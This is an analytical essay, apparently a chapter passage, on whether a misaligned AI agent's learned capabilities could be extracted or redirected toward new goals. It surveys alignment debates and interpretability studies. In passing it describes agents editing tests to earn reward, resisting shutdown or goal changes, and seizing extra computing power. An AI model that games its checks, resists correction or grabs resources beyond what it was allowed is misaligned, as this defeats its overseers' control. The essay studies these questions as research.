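In *A central AI alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Nate Soares (2022) writes that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well", like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. Many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Soares thinks a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about bags of apples. He sees no equally strong pull towards the goals that developers want, so AIs that develop the same capabilities could have different goals.

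Even badly designed training can teach general ability. Suppose a developer rewards an agent when its code passes a set of tests, and the agent learns to edit the tests. The agent isn't the honest programmer she wanted, but it has become more capable, because it had to understand the program, the tests and the computer they run on. General ability raises the score under many reward functions, including mistaken ones, while having exactly the intended goal raises it only if the developer has designed the reward very carefully.

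Agents can also correct their abilities after training. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned that every box from one supplier weighs 5 kilograms. When heavier boxes arrive, it drops some of them, which gives it a reason to weigh boxes before lifting them. It would have the same reason if it were stealing the boxes. Now suppose it has also learned to want empty shelves, because in training the shelves emptied as orders went out. If it throws the stock into a skip, it gets what it wants. It may notice that its owners are angry, but it has no reason to change its goal unless it already wants to please them.

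However, the robot discovers only the errors that get in its way. An agent that always heads for the exit of the corridor could believe anything about the lamp, and MuZero's models stayed inaccurate about moves that the agents rarely made. Self-correction therefore makes an agent most accurate about what it needs to know to reach its goal. A new owner can rely on the agent most if the new goal requires similar knowledge.

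Developers might be able to set an agent's goal, Soares's free parameter, during training, but the finished agent need not have a separate part that stores the goal and can be changed. Soares also predicts that AI systems will start to generalise far beyond their training, which he calls a "sharp left turn". He expects training that taught them to accept being shut down to fail then, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. If he is right, agents with different goals would tend to resist a new owner for the same reason that they tend to plan, which is that both help them achieve their goals.

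One commenter on his post asked why an agent should learn to pursue goals coherently as early as it learns to solve scientific problems. Even if the two abilities share an underlying structure, one could arrive much later. The commenter compared them to matter and energy, which are fundamentally the same thing, though people who control enormous amounts of energy still can't make matter in bulk. If scientific ability comes first, people may be able to use it for a while without much resistance.

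### Values that reach further than skills

Some people think values generalise further than abilities. Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. For example, a person can oppose engineered plagues without knowing how to make one. If training can give an agent judgements like this, they will cover outcomes that neither the agent nor its trainers can bring about yet.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also expects alignment methods to keep working as AI improves. He lists eight such methods, including training on human feedback, and eleven recent technical advances, including better ways to divide computation between model size and data. He expects some interference between the methods and the advances, but none that is catastrophic, and he recommends measuring it. His main exception is methods that depend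 on the details of a trained network's internal structure, because different designs probably contain different circuits. These include Wentworth's plan to retarget the search and edits like the one that moved the cheese, so someone who learned to redirect one agent by editing it might have to start again with the next.

The case for far-reaching values depends on an agent's judgements surviving when its options change. People's taste for sugar led them to fruit and honey, but once they invented ice cream, it led them to that instead. An agent that keeps making discoveries also keeps changing the situations its values have to cover. If people review each discovery, they can tell the agent what they want done with it, but an agent that makes a hundred discoveries between reviews has to extend its values to them on its own. The two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts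 of supervision.

This affects how far a salvager can trust a redirected agent. If values generalize widely, a new goal that works in tests should also work elsewhere. If only abilities do, the agent may be as capable as before but follow its new goal only in situations like the tests.

### What people inherited from evolution

Soares's central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it produced brains that can put someone on the moon, although it never selected for rocket engineering. People also use those brains to invent condoms. So selection for reproduction produced abilities that people now use for ends that have little to do with it, which looks like strong evidence that abilities can be put to new uses.

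Pope objects that evolution works very differently from AI training. Evolution adjusts the genome, and each brain then learns for itself over a lifetime. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. When most animals die, nearly everything they learned is lost, but culture allowed humans to pass some of it on. Pope estimates that if people passed on even one part in 10,000 of what they learned, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He thinks this explains the sudden rise in human ability, and that AI development has no similar bottleneck to remove.

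His second objection, which matters more for reuse, is that people in the ancestral environment and people today are different "training runs", because each person's brain learns afresh from the world around it. A rocket engineer grew up with schools and textbooks, rather than being trained as a hunter and then given a new goal. What she shares with the hunter is mostly an inherited way of learning. The nearest equivalent in AI is the network design and the training algorithm, which a salvager can use without the misaligned agent. Human evolution is therefore good evidence that one learning method can serve many goals, but weak evidence that a trained agent's skills can.

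Adults who change careers are a closer comparison. A burglar who becomes a security consultant keeps everything she knows about locks. But as with Benito, her final goal may not have changed, since she could be doing both jobs to earn money. Pope also considers learning within a lifetime more informative than evolution, though he says this is a very low bar.

Another of Soares's commenters pointed out that evolution selects behaviour directly, while a model-based AI system selects a world model, a reward function and a plan one by one. The commenter expects the plan to generalise best, since the system can test it in the world model in as many situations as its computing power allows. The reward function is harder to get right, because what people want is complicated and the data about it may contain systematic errors. The designers of such a system have already separated the goal from the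 rest, so a salvager would know where to change it without an argument from convergence.

### The missing step

The 1,000 lists of directions in the town show why convergence is not enough for reuse. Every list can get a walker to its own destination, so that ability is fully convergent, but no list can be given a new destination. The lists also share some entries. A junction at the end of a dead-end street has only one way out, so the 999 lists that include it have the same entry for it. That entry can be reused for any new destination except the dead end itself.

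A finding that agents with different goals all plan supports reuse only if the agents share a planner that would work equally well for each of their goals. They might instead each have a planner suited to one goal.

Convergence also doesn't make the old machinery expensive to replace. If nearly any training leads to good planning, training a new agent will too. Soares's bowl analogy therefore supports salvaging the old machinery only if that training is slow and expensive.

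### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers can use small networks that do arithmetic to check whether the same task leads to the same mechanism. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

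Many of these networks place the numbers around a circle. Some then add the two numbers' angles, a method that other researchers had already found and that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same position as 30°, where 1 is.

Other networks use a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza. It finds the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. For every pair that adds up to 1, such as 12 and 1, 6 and 7, or 10 and 3, the halfway point lies on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. The method works poorly when the numbers are opposite each other, because the halfway point is then the centre, whatever the answer. For example, the halfway point is the same for 1 and 7 as for 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10.

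Each network gives every possible answer $c$ a score and picks the highest. If neighbouring numbers are an angle $w$ apart, the two methods give

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Both scores are highest for the right answer. The extra factor in the Pizza's score depends on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle, and falls to zero when they are opposite. It is about 0.26 for 10 + 3 and about 0.97 for 12 + 1. Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the methods apart. When they isolated single circles in one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

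The Pizza's weakness is with pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. That network makes up for it by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that a pair that is opposite on one isn't opposite on another. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

Small changes in design determine which method a network learns. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that combines information from different input positions. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which simpler layers compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention, the networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Many networks used neither method cleanly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clear circles, as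 did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left detailed study of the remaining networks for later work.

These networks all had the same goal, and giving them different goals is unlikely to make their mechanisms more alike. Two agents that can both add, or both plan, may therefore do so with parts that are not interchangeable.

### One method, different parts

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong from weak universality. Strong universality is the claim that similar training gives every network the same internal features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that the networks share underlying principles but each implements them in its own, somewhat arbitrary way.

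They trained networks to combine the members of a mathematical group. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five books on a shelf form a group, and doing any two in a row is equivalent to some single rearrangement. The network receives two rearrangements, $a$ and $b$, and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both.

Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement $g$ by a grid of numbers, a matrix $\rho(g)$, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two rearrangements. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks do this multiplication and score each answer $c$ by

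$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. If $c$ is correct, the inverse matrix cancels the other two and leaves the identity matrix, which has the largest possible total. When the task is addition on a clock, each matrix is a rotation and the total is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is twice the Clock's score.

Chughtai and colleagues found this method in networks trained on seven groups, with two network designs and four random starting points for each. That supports weak universality. However, a group has several suitable sets of matrices, and networks with the same design and training data learned different ones. Across 50 random starts on the five-book task, most networks learned two sets. The most common were a set that records only whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, and a set of 4 × 4 matrices. Some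 learned other sets or more than two, and none learned the 6 × 6 set. They count this as strong evidence against strong universality.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues found. It argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. A neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds to others at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and several groups of neurons with different intervals together narrow down the answer. The paper also reports that when the numbers are relabelled, neurons from a Pizza network look the same as simpler neurons.

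Both accounts can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels of abstraction. The abstract level is very useful for working out how a new network does something, since someone who knows the general method knows what to look for. But taking a part out of one network and using it in another system requires the part to be compatible with that system.

Two networks can use the same algorithm and each work perfectly, yet fail when half of one is connected to half of the other. Suppose both use the Clock with one circle each. On the first network's circle, each number is 17/59 of a turn beyond the one before. On the second's, the step is 3/59. (Zhong and colleagues found both step sizes among the circles of a single network.) If someone connects the first half of the first network to the second half of the second, the combination gives 45 when the sum is 1 and 31 when the sum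 is 2. It is right only when the sum is 0, which happens once in 59 times.

Anyone who knows the two step sizes can correct every sum by multiplying the combined network's answer by 21 and taking the remainder after dividing by 59. The part is agent-specific, but the translation takes little computation. How hard a transplant is therefore depends on whether a simple translation exists and whether anyone can find it.

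### How alike large models are

Researchers can measure how similar two models' internal representations are. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they were trained on different kinds of data. If this is true, moving knowledge from one agent to another should get easier as agents improve.

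Two models' activations may have different numbers of dimensions, so researchers compare them indirectly. They give both models the same items and check how far the models agree on which items are similar. One test finds each item's nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many neighbours appear in both lists. Other tests, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities among all the items.

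Chance can make large models look more alike than they are. Suppose researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 10 layers each give 100 comparisons, and two with 40 layers give 1,600. If the scores were independent random numbers from a normal distribution, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average and the best of 1,600 about 3.4. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for such effects by comparing real scores with scores from shuffled data. After the correction, the growth in whole-set similarity with model size largely disappeared, while the growth in shared neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that they also found models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but agreement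 on the distances between those items does not grow in the same way. Two models might both place a spaniel next to a terrier, but at different distances.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the wider trend because of how it treats the best score over many layers. They regard convergence across the whole set as an open question. They also find that when models train independently, the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably. This counts against the idea that the same machinery appears regardless of what training rewards.

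The dispute depends on what counts as the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the hypothesis until its supporters say which differences they allow. A very permissive standard makes agreement nearly automatic. For example, if 1,000 items give 1,000 linearly independent lists of activations in one model, some linear map converts them exactly into any 1,000 lists from another model, even random ones. Models of different sizes generally can't meet a very strict standard, which requires the distances between lists to be the same in both.

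*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the representations converge to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found much more limited convergence in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The agreement was concentrated in the layers that process the input and didn't extend to the processes that turn this input into a decision. Untrained models with random parameters were even more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 on CKA, a measure of similarity, compared with 0.612. Some of the similarity must therefore come from the models' shared design. If this pattern holds for agents, what an agent knows about its inputs may be easier to transfer than its methods for deciding what to do.

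Most of this research provides only limited evidence about the effect of goals, because nearly all language models start by learning to predict text, and similarities among them may reflect that common goal. Agents with different goals would be a better test, especially if researchers compared the parts that predict the effects of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes that area as largely unexplored.

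Similar activation patterns also don't guarantee that one model can use another's parts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the measured similarity may partly reflect spurious correlations, and calls for more attention to what representations do in a task. Model stitching comes closer to testing that. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually through a small trained adapter, and test whether the combination still works. The effort of training the adapter is part of $C_{\text{reuse}}$, and similarity scores don't measure it.

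### Goals that change but share subproblems

Training may also affect whether an agent's machinery has separable parts. In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) studied this by evolving simple logic circuits in a computer. The circuits were built from NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. In each generation, the program kept the circuits that did best on the current goal and made altered copies of them.

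Each circuit had four inputs, $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$. XOR is the operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The two goals were

$$G_1 = (x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ AND } (z \text{ XOR } w), \qquad G_2 = (x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ OR } (z \text{ XOR } w)$$

The goal stayed the same in some runs and switched between $G_1$ and $G_2$ every 20 generations in others. Both goals require the same two XOR calculations and differ only in how they combine the results.

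Evolution under a fixed goal produced circuits that worked but had no clear division into parts. When the goal changed repeatedly, the circuits became modular, with separate blocks for the shared calculations, and they adapted quickly after each switch because only a few connections had to change.

In a textbook version of the circuit, an XOR takes four NAND gates, an AND takes two and an OR takes three. Building $G_2$ from scratch takes 11 gates, for two XORs and an OR. Someone who starts with a modular circuit for $G_1$ can keep the eight gates in its XOR blocks and build only the other three, so $R$ is 8/11, or about 0.73. A circuit that mixes the two XOR calculations may not have eight gates worth keeping, even though it computes $G_1$ just as well.

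Fixed and changing goals thus produced circuits that did the same thing but differed greatly in how easily they could be reused. The changing goals also had subproblems in common, which matters because if two goals share nothing, even a circuit with separate parts has no part to keep when the goal changes.

Kashtan and Alon found the same effect in small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of a grid of pixels. But they evolved these networks too, by random changes and selection. Most modern networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's weights together, so the result may not apply to them. XLand's agents were trained by gradient descent on goals with many shared subproblems, and they adapted to new tasks much faster than agents trained from scratch. This shows that skills transferred between tasks within the same agent, but a network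 can reuse skills without keeping them in separate parts. Varied goals may therefore make a large network easier to redirect without making its parts easier to extract.

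## Why understanding and values might not come apart

When Kashtan and Alon evolved circuits toward a fixed goal, the circuits worked, but their parts were tangled together. Several researchers expect a capable mind's understanding and values to become similarly entangled, so that nobody could take one and leave the other. Their arguments rule out different things, and some leave more options than they seem to for someone who wants to reuse an agent's abilities.

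### An idea needs a mind to use it

In 2022 the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asked whether a mind can learn a great deal without its values changing. He uses "values" loosely, for almost any way in which part of a mind controls the rest of it or the world. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An idea is usable only through a mind that connects it to other ideas and extends it to new cases.
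2. If understanding arrives faster than a mind can absorb it, something else has to do this work, and whatever does it is an agent.
3. A search strong enough to find a lot of new understanding will probably find such an agent.
4. So a mind that gains a lot of understanding either absorbs it, and its own values drift, or leaves it outside, and comes into conflict with the agent that holds it.

A computer can run a detailed 3D simulation of a coffee cup, but the simulation alone doesn't enable it to pick up a cup or talk about one. A person's idea of a cup lets her do both because it connects to the rest of her mind. Using some ideas involves the whole mind. For example, the advice to try an easier related question helps only someone who can think of such questions, answer them and see which parts of the answers apply to the original one.

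Someone who extracts an idea from an agent may therefore get the simulation without any of the connections. The simulation could still be useful, because the receiving system may be able to supply its own connections with some extra work.

The third step is the most doubtful. Benson-Tilsen reasons that solving hard problems requires understanding not contained in the problem statement, and that a program that finds a lot of this understanding probably has a general method and could keep finding more. He counts anything that keeps finding understanding almost without limit as a mind with agency. He claims only that a general method is likely, so a powerful search might still stay narrow.

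In 2023, Benson-Tilsen identified a case where an agent's abilities could be used safely whatever its goals. If a problem has a single answer that anyone can verify, an observer can ignore how a search program found it, provided the program works as intended. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, so an agent with terrible goals could safely supply the factors. The argument that understanding and values might be inseparable still applies where checking takes a lot of work. Someone can confirm Kirchhoff's laws, which describe currents and voltages in a circuit, by deriving them again, but few people could do this for everything they rely on. He also suspects that a body of understanding contains free choices that spot checks would miss.

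Conflict with an outside source can also be mild. People hire plumbers without learning plumbing, and the plumber's separate goals usually lead to nothing worse than a high bill. Benson-Tilsen raises a third possibility, which is to keep using the old values to make decisions and act on new understanding only when its consequences have a clear meaning in the old terms. This would avoid some drift but leave part of the new understanding unused.

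Benson-Tilsen's essay also contains good evidence for the general-tools view. Scientists studied radioactive materials out of curiosity about the world and hope for abundant energy, and their discoveries made nuclear weapons possible. The Manhattan Project also used ways of thinking that engineers and mathematicians had developed for less destructive purposes. He concludes that understanding sought for one goal helps agents with other goals.

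Nuclear physics was clearly not goal-specific. It depended on a kind of mind, because a physics paper is of little use to someone who can't follow it, but any trained physicist could use it, not just the people who made the discoveries. An AI's understanding might be harder to pass on. A layperson who overhears set theorists can tell that they are reasoning but can't follow or check the reasoning, and an AI that had gone far beyond human knowledge could leave everyone in that position.

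### Values spread through a mind

In 2025 Benson-Tilsen took the argument further in *Ah Motiva 2*. He proposes that a value is not one element of a mind among others, but consists of the mind's other elements. His reasoning starts from what it takes to want a particular thing:

1. To value something, a mind must be able to refer to it.
2. Referring to a thing requires perception, memory and skill.
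3. Those abilities are therefore part of what makes up the value.
4. So nobody can separate the value from the abilities.

A friendship, for example, includes a habit of noticing the friend in the street and skills that work best when the friend is there. These habits and skills support one another, so a chance meeting can revive a faded friendship. If someone lost every memory and expectation connected with her friend, she might still feel warmth when she saw him, but the feeling would probably fade because nothing else in her mind would sustain it.

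Benson-Tilsen's other example is a liking for blueberries, which involves eyes trained to spot them, hands that pick them and a memory of where they grow. One could object that the eyes and hands only serve a preference stored deeper in the brain. He replies that a person must know what blueberries are to like them, that she learns this by handling them, and that something has to play the role of her hands.

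The reply shows that the value depends on these abilities, but that doesn't make them part of it. When many values use the same abilities, it is difficult to remove one value cleanly, but adding a new one can be easier because it can use most of what is already there. For example, a person uses the same eyes to find blueberries and spot wasps, and doesn't need new eyes to find mushrooms after developing a taste for them.

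Benson-Tilsen's firm claim is only about human values as they are now. He asks whether a more cleanly designed mind would keep its values separate from its abilities, and answers "Maybe!" He also offers a partial counterexample, a commitment to parliamentary government, which affects how people make decisions on every subject without changing the subjects themselves.

A goal that consists of a procedure would be easier to replace, but it wouldn't stay in control without understanding. If a parliament can't make sense of a powerful new technology, power shifts to whoever can, even though the parliament's rules haven't changed. Similarly, a salvager could give an agent a clear decision procedure and later find that the agent makes its important decisions in ways the procedure doesn't cover.

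### When the concepts change under a goal

In 2024, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the best-known argument against cleanly dividing an agent into beliefs that improve and values that stay fixed. She rejects the strong orthogonality thesis, which in Arbital's version is the claim that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than achieving that goal. She also rejects the opposite view, that agents converge on the same final goals as they become more intelligent. Her "obliqueness thesis" is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing all agents into agreement.

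One of her arguments concerns an agent's ontology, its account of what kinds of things exist:

1. Agents express their goals in terms of an ontology.
2. As agents become more intelligent, they adopt more realistic ontologies.
3. Nobody has a satisfactory way to carry a goal from an old ontology to a new one.
4. So an agent's goal tends to change as its understanding grows.

Suppose an agent wants to keep the bedroom warm, and then learns that the bedroom contains a cupboard. The new floor plan only adds detail, so the goal carries over. Now suppose it learns that what it took for one bedroom is really two half-rooms in separate flats. It could heat either or both, and the old goal doesn't say which. If $f$ translates each state $x$ of the new ontology into the old one, the agent can define its new goal as

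$$U_{\text{new}}(x) = U_{\text{old}}\big(f(x)\big)$$

but a different translation $g$ may give a different goal. Taylor says the ideal translation would preserve the whole structure of the old ontology, and that changes in physics have not allowed this.

A large change in theory can make a goal ambiguous in principle but hardly affect it in practice. If someone wants two church bells to ring at the same moment, relativity makes her goal ambiguous, because observers who move differently disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. But if the churches are two kilometres apart, a listener on the ground and a passenger in a car at 30 metres a second disagree by less than a trillionth of a second, so the bell-ringer can ignore the ambiguity. It would become serious only if she wanted to ring bells on distant planets. An agent with ordinary tasks may therefore keep its goal through large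 changes in theory, while one that remakes the world is more likely to reach cases where different translations of its goal into the new theory disagree.

In the comments, one reader suggested that some general method might carry values across any change of ontology, and said that the failure to find such a method was weak evidence that none exists. Taylor replied that an agent could measure how much each translation distorts the old ontology and choose the one that distorts it least. But she thought choosing a measure would express a preference that rationality alone can't settle. She said she would change her mind if someone found a satisfactory solution.

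Her argument applies equally to any goal a salvager installs. Wentworth already worried that a target's meaning might change as the agent's concepts developed. A salvager could protect the goal by stopping the agent from learning after redirecting it, but then the agent couldn't adopt the new concepts that some discoveries require.

### Values built from the agent's own parts

Taylor also argues that values and machinery are linked because a goal can reuse concepts that the agent already has:

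1. Agents that take less information to specify are more likely to arise.
2. A goal that reuses parts of the agent's machinery takes less information to specify.
3. So a given kind of machinery tends to come with some goals more than others.

On her reading of strong orthogonality, the length of the shortest program for an agent is roughly the length for its intelligence plus the length for its goal, plus a constant. Reuse shortens the total. If $K$ stands for program length in bits and $I$ for the bits saved by reuse, then

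$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal}) - I + \text{constant}$$

Taylor imagines a mind that understands the world by comparing it to abstract algebraic structures. Such a mind could value those structures with little added to it.

The first step resembles Wentworth's size argument, and Vendrov's doubts apply to it too. Even if it holds, a correlation between goals and machinery doesn't make the goal hard to change, and may make it easier. Suppose an agent has about a million concepts and can aim at any of them. Specifying a new target then takes only about 20 bits, because $2^{20}$ is just over a million. Reusing the agent's concepts therefore makes it very easy to specify a goal that the agent can already express. Other goals remain hard to specify, because a salvager has to teach the agent a new concept.

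### One set of actions, two sets of beliefs

Another of Taylor's arguments affects attempts to infer what an agent believes. An observer who sees only an agent's choices can often explain them by several combinations of beliefs and values. Suppose two agents must cross a river, either by a bridge that may be broken or by a longer route.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the bridge is broken | 10% | 50% |
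| Value of trying the bridge if it is sound | 10 | 10 |
| Value of trying the bridge if it is broken | −50 | −5.6 |
| Value of the long route if the bridge is sound | 6 | 6 |
| Value of the long route if the bridge is broken | 6 | 0.7 |
| Expected value of trying the bridge | 4 | 2.2 |
| Expected value of the long route | 6 | 3.3 |

Both take the long route. B gives the broken bridge nine times as much weight relative to the sound one, but cares a ninth as much about what happens in that case. The two changes cancel for every possible action:

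$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w) = \sum_w \big[P(w)\,m(w)\big]\left[\frac{U(a,w)}{m(w)}\right]$$

Here $w$ is a possible state of the world, $a$ an action, and $m(w)$ any positive number. Rescaling the first bracket so the probabilities add up to 1 doesn't change which action is best.

Taylor infers that if beliefs change with intelligence, values probably do too, though she considers this weaker than some of her other arguments. The inference fails if the agent stores beliefs and values separately, because its behaviour can be ambiguous even then. But the ambiguity is a practical problem for anyone who wants to know A's estimate of the bridge but doesn't know A's goal. Richens and colleagues avoided it by giving the agent goals they chose. A misaligned agent may not accept an outsider's goals, so someone trying to reuse its abilities might have to look inside the network instead.

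### Whether the drift has a direction

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a post by a writer called lumpenspace, accepts Taylor's case and adds a claim about where values drift. Following the philosopher Nick Land, lumpenspace expects surviving agents to care increasingly about intelligence itself:

1. An agent with a narrow goal, such as making paperclips, has to keep translating that goal as its ontology changes.
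2. An agent that values intelligence and keeping its options open avoids much of this cost.
3. When agents compete, those with lower costs tend to win.
4. So the agents that last will tend to value intelligence for its own sake.

Lumpenspace doesn't expect such agents to be kind to people, and accepts that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible. Several readers therefore doubted that the post contradicts the orthogonality thesis, since the thesis is not about which agents will win a competition.

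How soon any of this would matter depends on how much translation slows an agent's growth, which nobody has measured. Suppose the paperclip-maker starts out equal to its rival, and its relative size falls by 1% in each round of competition. It would still be about 90% of the rival's size after 10 rounds, but only 0.004% after 1,000. An agent could win outright before the difference mattered. Lumpenspace calls this the strongest objection, and answers that even a sole ruler would need more intelligence to police its descendants and prepare for unknown threats, citing Rome and the British Empire as powers that did not escape the pressure to adapt. Another reader pointed out that ants do extremely well with little intelligence, and that simple agents that copy themselves quickly might outcompete clever ones.

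Lumpenspace says several findings would count against the argument. One would be that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in ontology. Another would be that, in complex environments, agents with narrow targets regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence.

A salvager with one agent in a laboratory is in a different situation because she decides which copies survive. Selection could work in her favour if she keeps the copies that do her task well. The argument is a bigger problem for her once the agent is out in the world with rivals. Any narrow goal she has given it would then put it at the same disadvantage as the goal of making paperclips.

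### A goal slot that forms too late

Nate Soares wrote in 2023 to correct a misunderstanding. Some readers thought he expected any practical AI to have a goal slot, and that the hard part would be putting the right goal in it. He actually expects the first minds that people build to have no such slot:

1. Early minds will be a mess of connected parts, with no distinct place for a goal.
2. As such a mind reflects on itself, it will resolve its internal conflicts in ways that depend on small details.
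3. By the time it is fully superintelligent, it will behave as though it has a particular goal, and will probably have a cleaner internal structure.
4. By then it won't let people change that goal.

So people who wait for a goal slot get one too late to use it. Soares thinks a mind with a stable goal slot could be built, but only by people who understand cognition far better than building a mind requires.

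One commenter suggested two possible meanings of "goal slot". The first is a place that holds the agent's current subgoal, such as "left foot forward", so that its parts can coordinate. The commenter expects most AIs to have something like this. The second is a place that permanently holds a final goal, which nothing lower down can change, and the commenter thinks such designs rarely work. A salvager who found only the subgoal slot could make the agent step with its other foot, but the agent would overwrite her instruction at the next step. She would have to keep supplying new instructions and do the higher-level planning herself.

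The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes doubted how much anyone can predict about the second step. If an agent's mess of habits leans towards some outcome, he saw no strong reason to expect that the agent would or would not pursue that outcome after reflection. That uncertainty weakens a plan that has to work, but it also weakens a prediction of near-certain failure. Byrnes also doubted that a stable superintelligence must have a particular behavioural goal. Soares replied that he expects ordinary training to fail here, but that this step might support about 90% confidence, not 99.9%.

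Neither of them thinks the process would be easy to control. Byrnes expects self-reflection to emerge from training because it helps with many goals, so developers would have no simple setting to adjust. He thinks intervening in how an agent reflects would be very hard, but not impossible.

The argument leaves a period when an agent is useful but can't yet resist being redirected. Redirecting it then doesn't require a separate slot for its goal, because further training can change many parts of the agent at once. Soares would say that the new goal may not survive the agent's later reflection. That is a serious problem for someone who wants a trustworthy superintelligence, but much less serious for someone who needs six months of engineering work and can switch the agent off afterwards.

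### Competence made of habits

Soares describes a mess that sorts itself out. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, two researchers debate whether a highly capable AI has to become that orderly. One of them, Matt, thinks an AI could pursue goals well in some contexts without having one goal that it pursues in all of them. His case comes to this:

1. Training can make an AI competent by teaching it many habits of thought and action that combine well.
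2. These habits depend on context, so the AI can plan carefully in one area and merely repeat what it has learned in another.
3. Such an AI may know a great deal that it never uses in its plans.
4. So it can do difficult work without containing a planner that someone could point at any goal.

Matt treats breadth of knowledge and breadth of goal-pursuit as separate dimensions. For example, an AI might choose its chess moves by looking ahead but its jokes by repeating ones it has heard. It might also know how to break into a server and take control of extra processors, yet never consider doing so when its own research runs short of computing power.

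His opponent accepts that understanding and values can differ in weaker systems, but not in one that can complete an original six-month research project. Such a project keeps producing new obstacles, so the AI must have learned to notice what it doesn't know and go looking for it. Training would have exercised this pattern in thousands of contexts, and it would be odd if it failed only when the AI needed extra processors. The opponent guesses that more than ten parts of any such project would be further from the training data than the steps needed to obtain them.

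An AI with patchy habits will often fail at long projects. If a project has ten new obstacles and the AI's habits deal with each one 90% of the time, the AI finishes only about 35% of projects. To finish 90%, it has to deal with each obstacle about 99% of the time. An AI with habits that reliable would look much like a general planner, at least within research.

Matt replies that reliability within research may still depend on accidental details. Some language models could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, couldn't name her son, so whether a model can retrieve a fact depends on how it learned that fact. He also imagines training an AI to do research in one scientist's style. He expects this to limit which ideas the AI considers, without giving it a goal of imitating that scientist. His opponent thinks that after six months the AI might notice which kinds of ideas it never considers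 and deliberately widen its search.

That objection relies on the AI reflecting on its own habits. A third participant suggests developers could block high-level reflection while leaving everyday reflection intact, since people can work for decades without examining what their work is for. Matt's opponent doubts this would last, because solving hard problems sometimes requires rethinking the whole strategy.

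If Matt is right, giving an agent a new goal does little good if the agent lacks suitable habits. An AI with excellent research habits could move from one research question to another but might be poor at running a hospital, even if it had read everything about hospitals. Its knowledge would still be worth extracting. It could also need fairly little further training, because the training would only have to connect existing knowledge to new habits.

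### Values in how an agent divides the world

Even an agent with a general planner has to choose which possibilities to consider when planning. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) argues that some of a person's values lie in that choice. Its example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" Someone with the same tastes who asks "spicy or mild?" may end up eating something else.

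1. People can't plan over every detail of the world, so they divide it into rough options and outcomes.
2. These divisions affect what they choose, even when their explicit values stay the same.
3. The divisions come partly from past values, language and culture, and nobody could work them out from a person's present values.
4. So the divisions are part of what a person values.

As evidence for the third step, Aronowitz cites a study in which people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when something changed direction, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion.

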